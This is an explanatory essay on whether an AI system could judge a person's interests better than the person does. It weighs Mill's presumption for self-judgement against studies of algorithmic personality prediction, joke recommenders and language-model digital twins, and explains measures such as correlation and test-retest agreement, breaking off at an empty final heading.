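# Whether an AI could know a person's interests better than that person

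## What would it mean to know someone's interests better than they do?

A person's interests are what is good for that person, whether or not the person wants it or believes it to be good. People have long presumed that adults judge their own interests better than anyone else can. The others who might judge were usually relatives, doctors, employers and officials, each with a partial view and limited time. By contrast, a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about material it is given, can read everything a person has written in ten years. Such models already predict many of a person's survey answers and personality scores. Whether that could amount to knowing what is good for the person is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one. Who should decide is a separate question. A doctor may know better than a patient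 which treatment would serve the patient, and the patient may still have every right to refuse it.

### Five things an outsider might know

Suppose a nurse, Ruth, has two job offers. One is to run a ward at a large city hospital. The other is at a small clinic, with lower pay and regular hours. Ruth prefers the hospital job. She has given an AI assistant access to eight years of her messages, and it recommends the clinic.

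The assistant might be able to use eight years of messages to make a fair estimate of the traits a personality questionnaire measures, such as how anxious, sociable or orderly she is. It could infer little about her interests from those traits alone, since many anxious people run wards and thrive.

The assistant might know what Ruth will say if she is asked how much promotion matters to her. This is knowledge of her self-reports (what a person says about their own traits, feelings or preferences), and her answer could be wrong.

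The assistant might know what Ruth will choose. It may be quite sure that she will take the hospital job, yet recommend against it. Both the prediction and the recommendation could be correct, so predicting her choices well can't be the same as finding out what is good for her.

The AI might know how Ruth will feel afterwards. Perhaps the messages show that she has led a team twice before, and that both times she started out excited and ended up writing to her sister at midnight about rotas.

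The AI might also know what is good for Ruth, which is the point in dispute. On some theories of wellbeing (how well a life goes for the person living it), what is good for her depends only on how she feels over the years. On others, it includes achievement or getting what she wants, so the clinic could leave her more cheerful but worse off.

An AI can gain one of these kinds of knowledge without gaining another, in practice as well as in principle. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) separately scored a language model's predictions of the traits, answers and choices of 1,052 US adults. Giving the model people's interviews and survey responses instead of a demographic profile improved its predictions of other survey answers and personality scores, but not of choices in games for real money. The researchers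 did not try to measure what was good for anyone.

### The claim in full

The claim "The assistant knows Ruth's interests better than she does" is missing most of the details needed to check it. A complete version would say that a particular system judges what is good for a particular person more accurately than that person does. It would also specify the kind of decision, the information each of them has, and the standard for deciding which judgment is correct. Changing any of these details may make a true claim false.

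It is easy to overlook what information each side has. Suppose Ruth has forgotten the midnight messages, and when the assistant shows them to her, she takes the clinic job. The assistant had better records, and its advantage ended once she saw them. Suppose instead that she rereads everything, still thinks the hospital job is better for her, and is mistaken. Then the assistant has shown better judgement on the same evidence, which is a much stronger claim. Ruth can also have information the assistant lacks, such as what she learned from an afternoon with the ward team that she never wrote about.

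"Better" also needs a scope. An adviser can be better on average across all of someone's decisions, better in one domain such as work, or better in a particular case, and none of these guarantees the next. Suppose that, over many decisions of every sort between two options, the assistant picks the better option 70% of the time and Ruth 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 46 decisions out of 100, and the assistant will be right in 28 of those. Ruth will be right in the other 18, or about four in ten disagreements, even though the assistant is better on average. Those averages include decisions about things like phone contracts and insurance, and Ruth may do better on decisions about her career. If she gets 80% of those right and the assistant still gets 70%, the assistant will be right in only 14 of every 38 disagreements about jobs.

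Even a small advantage in judging someone's interests can be useful. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) retell a calculation about baseball by the psychologist Robert Abelson. A batter's skill has almost no visible effect on a single turn at bat, but over the roughly 550 turns in a season it helps separate the teams near the top from the last-place team. Similarly, an assistant with a slight advantage could improve a person's life through hundreds of small recommendations, yet deserve little deference on a single big decision about a job.

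Even for one decision, "better" can mean two things. The assistant's answer may be right and Ruth's wrong, which would sometimes happen even if the assistant chose by flipping a coin. Or the assistant may have better grounds for its answer than Ruth has for hers. Only the second meaning is close to what people ordinarily mean by knowing.

### Mill's presumption

The classic statement of the case for Ruth is in chapter IV of *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill wrote that even "the most ordinary man or woman" can know far more about how they feel and what their situation is than anybody else can. The surrounding passage treats three different advantages as one, and an AI system threatens some of them more than others.

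One advantage is information about a person's circumstances. The outsiders Mill had in mind were society and its officials, who apply general rules to people whose situation they see only from the outside. An assistant with eight years of Ruth's messages doesn't fit that description very well. It may recall her circumstances of five years ago better than she does, but only what she wrote down.

Motivation also matters. Mill thought that, except in cases of close attachment, nobody else cares about a person's wellbeing nearly as much as that person does. This is a reason to expect Ruth to look carefully, but a weaker reason to expect her to see accurately, because wanting a job can also make someone careless about the evidence against it. The assistant has no stake in the outcome, though the company that sells it might.

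Another part of Mill's case is that people have special access to their own feelings. Ruth feels excited at the thought of the ward, while the assistant has to infer her excitement from what she says and does. More data seems to weaken this part of the case least, but it only concerns feelings, and mostly present ones. To conclude that Ruth also knows her interests best, we have to assume that whoever knows her feelings best will draw the best conclusions from them.

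Mill did allow that outsiders can know some things better. In chapter 5, *Applications*, he imagines someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. A bystander may pull him back, since he has no desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill held that only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Jonathan Riley, who writes on Mill, finds the same division between facts and trade-offs in Mill's main argument. A competent woman may sometimes act imprudently, but nobody is better placed to judge what is good for her "as she conceives it", provided she has the easily available public information about external things. If Ruth's good is simply her good as she conceives it, the assistant can correct her about external facts, such as staff turnover at the hospital, but about very little else.

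In his writing on political economy, Mill himself limited this presumption. He thought it legitimate only when a person's judgement rests on actual experience, especially present experience, and close to worthless when someone makes a binding commitment for the distant future without knowing what it involves. Ruth's case falls somewhere in between, because she knows nursing well and can resign, but she has never run this ward.

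The presumption is a generalisation about who tends to be reliable, so it can have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that if the objection to overriding people for their own good is that outsiders usually misjudge it, the objection lapses whenever an outsider gets it right. Similarly, the fact that Ruth usually judges best is a reason to doubt the assistant, but good enough evidence that the assistant judges well could outweigh it. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, answers criticism of the "best judgement" argument by narrowing it to particular situations in which a person's own judgement should be decisive. That seems right for the question of knowledge too, because it replaces a sweeping claim about everyone with narrower ones that evidence could support or undermine.

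### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence comes as one of three measures.

Percentage accuracy is the share of questions on which a prediction matches the person's actual answer. It means little without a baseline. Park and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing scored 35% on them, and predicting each question's most common answer for everyone scored 59.3%. So a system could get nearly six in ten of Ruth's answers right while knowing nothing about Ruth in particular.

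Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Zero means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Because *r* is abstract, Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, suggest turning it into a probability. The heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40, so a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height, compared with 50% if their heights were unrelated. For scores that follow a bell curve, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians.

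| Correlation | Chance of being above average on one measure, given above average on the other | Something of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | The average published finding in social and personality psychology |
| 0.5 | 67% | Slightly stronger than height and weight in US adults (0.44) |
| 0.9 | 86% | People's choices in money games and their own choices two weeks later |

The first two comparisons come from Funder and Ozer, and the last comes from Park and colleagues. Correlations are often less useful for predicting one individual than people hope. In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, Gardner and Neufeld divided people into tenths on each of two measures and calculated how often someone lands in the same tenth on both. By chance, this would happen 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, which psychologists have traditionally counted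 as large, it happens 17% of the time on average, and with a correlation of 0.9, it happens 36% of the time.

A high correlation can also occur alongside large errors. A system that placed everyone exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation and be wrong about every person. The study by Park and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Using only demographic profiles, the model estimated personality scores that correlated at 0.73 with people's own. Its average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as the error from assigning everybody the sample average. A correlation of this kind also compares people with one another. It can show that a system puts Ruth in roughly the right place among other nurses for anxiety, but ranking her against other people doesn't settle which of two jobs would be better for her.

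Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked again, usually two weeks later in the studies most relevant to this question. On the General Social Survey items it was 79.5%, so people changed their answer about one time in five. Researchers use this figure as a benchmark because it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match answers that the person wouldn't repeat.

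A model's accuracy can exceed a person's own consistency, however. Suppose Ruth has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and reports it nine times in ten, slipping at random otherwise. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time: 81% when both are her settled view and 1% when both are slips. A model that always gives her settled view will match her answers 90% of the time. It would predict them better than her own earlier answer does, without having any information about the subject that she lacks. Consistency also doesn't show that a person is right. Ruth could say every fortnight for years that promotion matters most to her and be wrong each time.

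### How the standard can settle the contest

All these measures score the system against the person's own answers or choices. That suits a study of prediction, but it can't show that a system knows someone's interests better than they do, because any disagreement between the two counts as the system's mistake. The assistant that recommends the clinic would be marked wrong if Ruth signed with the hospital, however the job turned out.

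Other standards favor one side just as strongly. If what is good for Ruth is whatever she sincerely thinks is good for her, she knows her interests best by definition. If it is a score built from salary, blood pressure and years in post, a system with records on thousands of nurses starts with a large advantage, and Ruth might fairly object that nobody asked her whether those things mattered. Philosophers often propose informed preference, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. By that standard, either Ruth or the assistant could turn out to know her interests better. But somebody has to work out what the better-informed Ruth would want, and if the assistant does that, it is judging its own accuracy.

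Ruth's own verdict after a year in the job is a more promising test, because either she or the assistant could turn out to have been wrong. But it still favours a theory on which her later satisfaction is what matters. She will also have lived only one of the two years she was choosing between.

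## Do algorithms judge personality and taste better than friends and family do?

The popular idea that a computer can know people better than their families do comes largely from one study of Facebook data. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Likes, the bands, films, articles and products they had "liked" on Facebook. The questionnaire measured the "Big Five", the broad traits that personality researchers use most: openness (curiosity and interest in new things), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low).

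The researchers identified which Likes went with high or low scores on each trait. For example, people who liked Salvador Dalí or meditation tended to score high on openness. A statistical model could then estimate someone's scores from their Likes alone. Volunteers also invited Facebook friends and relatives to rate them; 17,622 people received one such rating and 14,410 received two. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

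That gap is small. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, if the model rates Ruth above average on a trait, there is a 69% chance that she also scores above average on her own questionnaire, compared with 66% if a friend does.

The model judged personality more accurately when it had more Likes to work from. According to the University of Cambridge's press release, *Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), it needed ten Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227, enough for the model to do better than a parent or sibling but not a spouse. The researchers said that AI of this kind "has the potential to know us better than our closest companions".

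### An uneven contest

The friends were at a disadvantage because they answered only ten questions, about two per trait. Short questionnaires are noisy, since one hasty answer can move the whole score. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error, and random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of that share. If the ten-question form had a reliability of 0.6, a perfect measure of what the friends thought would have correlated with people's own scores at 0.49/√0.6, or 0.63, above the model's 0.56. If the reliability were about 0.77, the two would be equal. A longer form would still have contained some error, so it wouldn't have raised the friends' correlation all the way to that of a perfect measure, but the form's length could account for the model's small lead.

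The choice of standard is a bigger problem for the popular claim. Accuracy meant agreement with the person's self-report, so the model could outdo the friends but never the person. The model had also learned from thousands of other people's self-reports, so it was learning to predict any tendency people share to flatter themselves. Suppose Ruth thinks she is very organised, but her sister, who has seen her messy kitchen, disagrees. By this standard, a model that predicts Ruth's high opinion of herself is more accurate than her sister.

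*A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (Rau, Grosz and Back, 2025) similarly argues that self-reports on short questionnaires are a poor standard for judging the accuracy of first impressions, because people interpret the abstract questions differently and like to look good. It recommends using several standards together, including whether different judges agree and whether a judgement predicts behaviour, which researchers rarely test because it is hard.

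Youyou and colleagues tried both tests. Their computer models agreed with one another more than human judges did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes. The other test bears more directly on self-knowledge, because in it the person could do worse than the model.

### Where the model beat the person's own ratings

For this test, the researchers measured how well each set of personality scores predicted 13 outcomes. The model's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did. They also did better than the person's own scores on four of the 13: substance use, field of study, number of Facebook friends and Facebook activity.

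Two of those four concern Facebook, where the model got its data. The other two have a subtler problem, because the model's score for a trait is a weighted sum of Likes and can include information that has little to do with the trait. Suppose the model gives Ruth a low score for conscientiousness partly because she likes three breweries. If that score predicts her drinking better than her questionnaire does, those Likes may be the reason, and the model could even have measured her conscientiousness less accurately than she did.

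Ruth also knows how much she drinks. The researchers measured substance use by asking the volunteers, so the model had no information about their drinking that they lacked. It predicted their substance use better than a questionnaire about their general character did, but such a questionnaire is an indirect way to find out how much someone drinks.

Still, the result shows that people's descriptions of their own character leave out useful information, some of which is visible in their behaviour. Both machines and other people can pick it up. Oltmanns and colleagues (2022) studied people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks and found that personality ratings by someone who knew them predicted their daily activity and body mass index better than their own ratings did.

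### Language models as judges of character

The Facebook model learned from a large set of completed questionnaires, but a language model can estimate people's traits from their words without any training for the task, an approach called zero-shot. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave people's Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average, well below the correlation for friends' judgments in the Facebook experiment.

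A later experiment suggests that a model's accuracy depends heavily on what it gets to read. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, 2024), people chatted with a bot built on GPT-4. When the bot steered the conversation towards topics that reveal personality, its estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.44. The correlation fell to 0.22 when the bot put more weight on keeping the chat natural, and to 0.12 when it behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant. At 0.12, someone the bot rates above average on a trait has only about a 54% chance of scoring above average on the questionnaire, compared with 50% for a random guess. Someone who mainly uses an assistant to tidy up emails gives it very little information about their personality.

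The best recent results come from people talking freely about their lives. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial language models spontaneous streams of thought from one group of people and daily video diaries from another. The models' scores agreed with people's self-reports as well as, or better than, friends' and relatives' ratings usually do. Averaging the scores across models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

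The closest thing to new evidence that AI beats friends and family is easy to overstate. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the AI's scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or relatives' ratings did. But it also explains that the study, which covered a little over 160 people, did not test the AI against judgements from friends or family. Those ratings came from other studies of other people. The participants in this study talked to a camera every day, and people willing to do that may be unusually easy to read, in which case their friends and relatives might also have judged them better than usual.

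The models' task also suited this standard, because the researchers asked them to answer the personality questions as each person would. A model with evidence that Ruth was wrong about herself should still have repeated her mistake. According to the university, it remains an open question whether such models can predict major life outcomes, such as health or career success, better than people's own ratings do.

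Still, the models needed impressively little text. The same team describes the diaries in more detail in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). Each day, 108 people spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event: what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The average entry was 120 words long and the average person recorded 15, so the models had about 1,800 words per person. From these, six models rated five kinds of psychiatric symptom, such as negative emotion and impulsive behaviour.

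Averaged over the study, the models' ratings correlated with people's own daily reports at 0.42. The correlation was 0.28 for whether a person was having a worse day than usual, so the models were better at telling which people were generally more distressed than at following one person's daily changes. Each of the models' ratings was also related to symptoms that trainee psychologists had identified in clinical interviews. The interviews are a useful check beyond questionnaires, though they also rely heavily on what the person says.

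Other recent studies found much weaker agreement. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on people's Facebook posts from two consecutive years. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, even after averaging over both models and both years and correcting for error in the questionnaires. Zhu (2025) tested four models on 555 interviews and found no correlation above 0.27. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) found higher correlations, from 0.38 to 0.58, when a chatbot led people through a guided conversation, but it had only 33 participants.

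| Judge | Material | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model (Youyou and colleagues) | Facebook Likes | 0.56 |
| Friends and relatives (Youyou and colleagues) | Knowing the person | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | Facebook status updates | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chatbot (Peters) | Chat steered towards personality | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 chatbot (Peters) | Ordinary use as an assistant | 0.12 |
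| Four language models (Zhu) | Interviews | 0.27 at most |
| Chatbot (Matšenas and colleagues) | Guided conversation | 0.38 to 0.58 |

These studies used different questionnaires and different people, so the table can't support a precise ranking, but it does make it hard to defend a general claim that AI judges character better than friends do. Training seems to help, as does good material. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* scored a large sample of written answers and found that untrained language models agreed least with self-reports, while more sophisticated and customised ones agreed more. Several of the models in the table are also old, and newer ones may get more out of the same text. But even a better model can't recover what someone never wrote down, which includes a lot of what a friend of twenty years has seen.

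### Predicting what someone will find funny

Taste allows a clearer comparison than personality. Whether Ruth is "organised" depends on what she takes the word to mean, but if she hears a joke and rates it as funny, she is less likely to be wrong. Friends should have an advantage here too, since they have often spent years laughing at the same things.

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with a recommender system, the kind of program that suggests films or songs based on ratings, at predicting how someone would rate jokes. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, as Dina Gerdeman reported in *It's No Joke*. Each person saw how their companion had rated a few of the jokes and then guessed the companion's ratings of others. The recommender, working from the same few ratings, was right about 61% of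 the time, compared with about 57% for the companions. Across the paper's experiments, the recommender did better than strangers, friends and family members, but people were still reluctant to rely on it.

The recommender did this through collaborative filtering, which requires no understanding of jokes. MIT News explains the method using the example of a film service. The program gives every other user a similarity score based on how closely their past ratings match those of the person it is advising. It then predicts the person's rating of a new film by averaging other users' ratings of it, giving more weight to users with higher similarity scores.

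*Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) gives an example that shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. Sofia is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. Five friends have seen both, and she and her friends have all given three other superhero films ratings out of five.

| | John | Linda | Bob | Mary | Lou | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
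| *Superman* | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| *Spiderman* | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *X-Men* | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| *Batman* | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| *Fantastic Four* | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | ? |

Bob's ratings of the first three films are identical to Sofia's, and he slightly preferred *Fantastic Four* to *Batman*. But John's and Linda's ratings also correlate strongly with hers, at 0.98 and 0.93, and both of them loved *Batman*. Mary's correlation with Sofia is only 0.16, and Lou's is −1, since he liked the films in the opposite order. Leaving Lou out and weighting the other four friends' ratings by their correlations gives Sofia a predicted rating of 3.8 for *Batman* and 2.5 for *Fantastic Four*. So the method recommends *Batman*, contrary to Bob's preference. This may be the right choice, because agreement on three films is weak evidence that Bob shares Sofia's taste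 in general.

Sofia could do this calculation herself. Analytis and colleagues point out that predicting one's own taste from other people's ratings is the same mathematical problem as predicting somebody else's. A recommender just has far more ratings and can do the arithmetic quickly. Ruth's assistant had a similar advantage, because it had kept her old messages and she had forgotten them.

Yeomans and colleagues compared the recommender with other people guessing someone's ratings of jokes, but not with that person's own guesses about which jokes they would enjoy. That comparison would be hard to arrange, because people usually have to hear a whole joke before they can guess whether they would enjoy it.

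The joke result may not extend to other kinds of taste either. Two years before the joke study appeared in print, Analytis and colleagues described the few existing comparisons of human and automatic recommenders as inconclusive, with people doing better in some settings and algorithms in others.

### People with unusual tastes

Averages also hide large differences between people. Analytis and colleagues studied these differences using data from Jester, a website where people rated jokes from −10 to +10. Most large collections of ratings have many gaps, but about 14,000 Jester users had rated all 100 jokes, so the researchers could hide some of a person's ratings and check predictions against them. They sorted these users into communities of 250, roughly the number of people someone might know, and tested how well several methods predicted which of two jokes a person would find funnier.

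Copying a random member of the community gave the right answer 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.11 on average, so people's senses of humour are only slightly alike. Following the whole community's average opinion gave the right answer more than 70% of the time for people with the most mainstream tastes, but less than half the time for those whose tastes ran against the crowd's.

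Giving more weight to similar people can help, but finding them takes a lot of data. When the researchers gave the methods a person's ratings of only five jokes, simple averaging was best for more than four-fifths of people. Weighting by similarity did better than the average of the whole community after about 15 jokes. With 75 jokes, simple averaging was best for only one person in ten.

More data helps some people with unusual tastes more than others. Suppose two people are equally far from the mainstream. One loves absurd puns, as do a dozen others in the community, and a program that finds those dozen can predict the pun-lover's ratings fairly well. The other person's ratings resemble nobody's, so the program has no one to learn from. Analytis and colleagues compared people who were equally far from the mainstream and found that prediction accuracy differed by up to ten percentage points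 between those whose similarity to others varied a lot and those for whom it varied little.

This also suggests that much of the recommender's advantage over spouses may have come from predicting which jokes most people find funny. It had only a few ratings from each person, and in the Jester simulation, so few ratings were not enough to identify similar people reliably. A program that relies mostly on a joke's general popularity could still predict a woman's ratings better than a husband who knows her sense of humour well.

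An assistant that learned from thousands of other nurses' careers would have the same problem. It would give its best advice to nurses who want roughly what most nurses want. If Ruth is unusual, its average accuracy would overstate how well it could advise her, and she might need to tell it a lot about herself before it could do better. For this reason, Analytis and colleagues recommend measuring how well recommenders perform for each person instead of reporting one average.

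### From a trait to a want

Even a perfect personality score would leave most of the work of judging a person's interests still to do. The Big Five traits are summaries, so two people can get the same score in different ways. One nurse might keep immaculate records but often arrive late, while another is always punctual but keeps disorganized records, and both could score the same on conscientiousness. Stewart and colleagues (2022) found that when traits predict life outcomes, narrow characteristics like these are often responsible, and single questionnaire items can capture them better than the broad scores. Averaging them into one score loses some of what an adviser would most like to know.

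Some evidence, gathered under very favourable conditions, suggests that traits can help a model guess preferences. For *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 imaginary preferences, each designed to express a high or low level of one Big Five trait. A language model then had to pick which of four options a person would want. With no information about the person, it was right 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it saw five of the person's preferences from other areas of life, all expressing the relevant trait, it was right 63% of the time. When the five preferences expressed a mixture of traits, it was right only 29% of the time.

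Real histories are mixed and unlabelled. In a further test, the model had to find the relevant preferences in a mixed history, and the researchers' best method raised its accuracy from 30% to 43%. But the researchers had written the people in the test so that their preferences followed from their traits. In one example, an anxious traveller chooses a three-hour layover over a 45-minute one for peace of mind. A real anxious traveller might choose the shorter layover to get to her daughter's school play on time.

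## Can a model predict a person's answers as well as their own earlier answers do?

Giving a language model a lot of information about a person and asking it to answer questions as they would is a more direct way to find out what they want than using personality scores. Researchers call the result a simulation, or a digital twin. They measure how often its answers match the person's, and compare that with how often people give the same answers when asked again. The best simulations don't yet match people's answers as often as people repeat them. Even if one did, that wouldn't be enough to show that it knew the person's mind as well as they did, though many people would draw that conclusion.

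### Building and scoring a simulation

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues had 1,052 participants each spend about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which asked questions from a script written by other researchers. It asked first for the person's life story, then about family, work, health, money, religion and politics. When an answer lacked detail, a language model wrote a follow-up question. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

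The simulation is a long prompt for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The prompt contains the person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, followed by up to four new questions and their answer options. It instructs the model to answer exactly as this person would by picking one of the options. The researchers count a pick as correct only if it exactly matches the person's first-round answer, so "agree" is wrong if the person chose "strongly agree".

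When the model predicted a person's answer to a survey question, the researchers removed that answer from the prompt. They also dropped 27 questions from the scoring because the interview included almost the same questions. Even so, the two-hour interviews revealed many of the answers. In a check of 200 transcripts, people had stated the answer to about one question in ten, and had stated or implied it for about four in ten. For example, someone who has been on disability for 17 years doesn't have a supervisor at work, and someone who uses credit unions because she no longer trusts banks probably won't report much confidence in banks.

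So a good part of the simulation's success comes from using what people said in their interviews. Ruth's friends also know many of her opinions because she has told them. Some kinds of question are therefore much easier than others. Participants had stated or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of questions about politics. On questions whose answers they had neither stated nor clearly implied, the simulation was still about five percentage points more accurate than one built from demographic facts.

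### What 92% means

The table shows how well different predictions matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last two columns compare each result with people's own consistency in two ways.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance from 59.3% to 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
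| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The simulation's score of 72.8% is 92% of people's own consistency, 79.5%. But always giving the most common answer, which treats Ruth exactly like everyone else, scores 75% by the same measure. It makes more sense to measure the simulation's improvement over that baseline. In raw scores, people's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above the baseline and the simulation is 13.5 points above it, or 67% of the way, which is still impressive. Almost all of that improvement comes from what people said about themselves, because the five demographic facts cover only 5% of the distance.

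The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which means they trained it further, using other participants' answers to the same questions they wanted it to predict. It reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% with demographic facts alone. A much older statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, can't read interviews, but it reached 72.6% with demographics and survey answers. When thousands of answers to the same questions are available, ordinary statistical methods can predict about as well as a frontier language model that has only the individual's own material. Unlike those methods, the language model can attempt a question nobody has answered before.

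Comparing 72.8% with 79.5% also slightly favors the simulation. The 79.5% is how well people's first answers match their answers two weeks later, while the 72.8% is how well the simulation matches answers from the same round as the material in its prompt. If Ruth was gloomy when she filled in the survey, her mood may have affected both the answers the model read and the answers it was predicting. When the simulation is also scored against people's answers two weeks later, its accuracy falls to 70.7%, almost nine points below that of people's own earlier answers.

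Better models may narrow the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 was 72.8% accurate with interviews and surveys, compared with 68.3% for GPT-4o in an earlier analysis of the same participants.

### Why a model could pass 79.5%

A model can predict a person's answers better than their own earlier answers do, because those earlier answers contain random slips. Ruth slipped one time in ten, so a model that knew her settled view predicted 90% of her answers correctly, while her own earlier answers predicted 82%.

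The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how far above 79.5% a model could score. If every survey question had been yes-or-no, and everyone had been equally reliable on all of them, 79.5% agreement would mean that people gave their settled view about 88% of the time. A model that had worked out all those settled views would also score about 88%. This is a simplification, since many questions have more than two options and some people really do change their minds in two weeks.

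Ruth could get most of the same benefit without AI by answering the question on three separate days and taking the majority answer. If her slips were independent, that answer would match her settled view 97% of the time. It would match her next answer 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a single earlier answer. A model that reads a hundred related answers can cancel out slips in a similar way.

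So a future simulation that scored 82% on the General Social Survey would record people's opinions more reliably than one completed questionnaire does. The score wouldn't show that the model had found anything in those opinions that would surprise the people who hold them.

### Personality and money

Self-reports also helped the model predict personality. The correlation between its predicted scores on five traits and the person's own scores was 0.73 with demographic facts and 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 between people's own scores two weeks apart. The average error on the five-point scale fell from 0.65 to 0.47, while people's own scores differed by 0.30 between the two sessions. In the survey condition, the researchers removed every answer about the trait being predicted, so the model couldn't use Ruth's other answers about anxiety to predict her anxiety score.

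In games played for money, however, simulations built from two-hour interviews and a long survey predicted people's choices no better than simulations built from demographic facts. In one game, participants received $5 and decided how much to share with someone who had no say. In another, four people each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the simulations built from interviews and surveys and 0.27 for those built from demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

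People's own earlier choices were closer to their later ones than the simulations' choices were, with an average error of 0.21. This means people were not just choosing at random, and the simulations missed something consistent about individuals. One reason is that the simulations tended to choose like someone who only wanted to maximise their earnings, a fault that researchers call hyper-rationality. Another is that the interviews contained little relevant information. Nobody said in their interview how they would play, and the model could find a basis for an inference in only about 5% of cases.

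Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and which values they express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The stakes in these games were small, and a single choice about $5 isn't much like a choice about a career. But an interview with Ruth could have the same limitation. She might talk for two hours about how much she values time with her patients, and the transcript could still be a poor guide to whether she would give up some of that time for a promotion.

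### New questions for the same people

Researchers at Columbia University got much less encouraging results when they asked people about a wider range of subjects. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Digital twins, which are models built from each person's answers, had seemed to do well on questions held back from the same survey. Their accuracy was about 72%, which is 88% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers as predictions.

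For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited 1,784 of these people back for 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes. The studies covered topics such as sharing news articles, applying for jobs, buying luxury goods and letting algorithms screen job candidates. Each person's twin, built with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.748 with the full set of answers. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. By this measure, hundreds of answers about someone's personality, reasoning and tastes added almost nothing once the model had demographic facts such as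 their age, income and politics.

The full set of answers helped the twins tell people apart, but only a little. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. At 0.20, if Ruth's twin gives an above-average answer to a question, there is about a 56% chance that Ruth does too. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best result was only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

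### Two kinds of correlation

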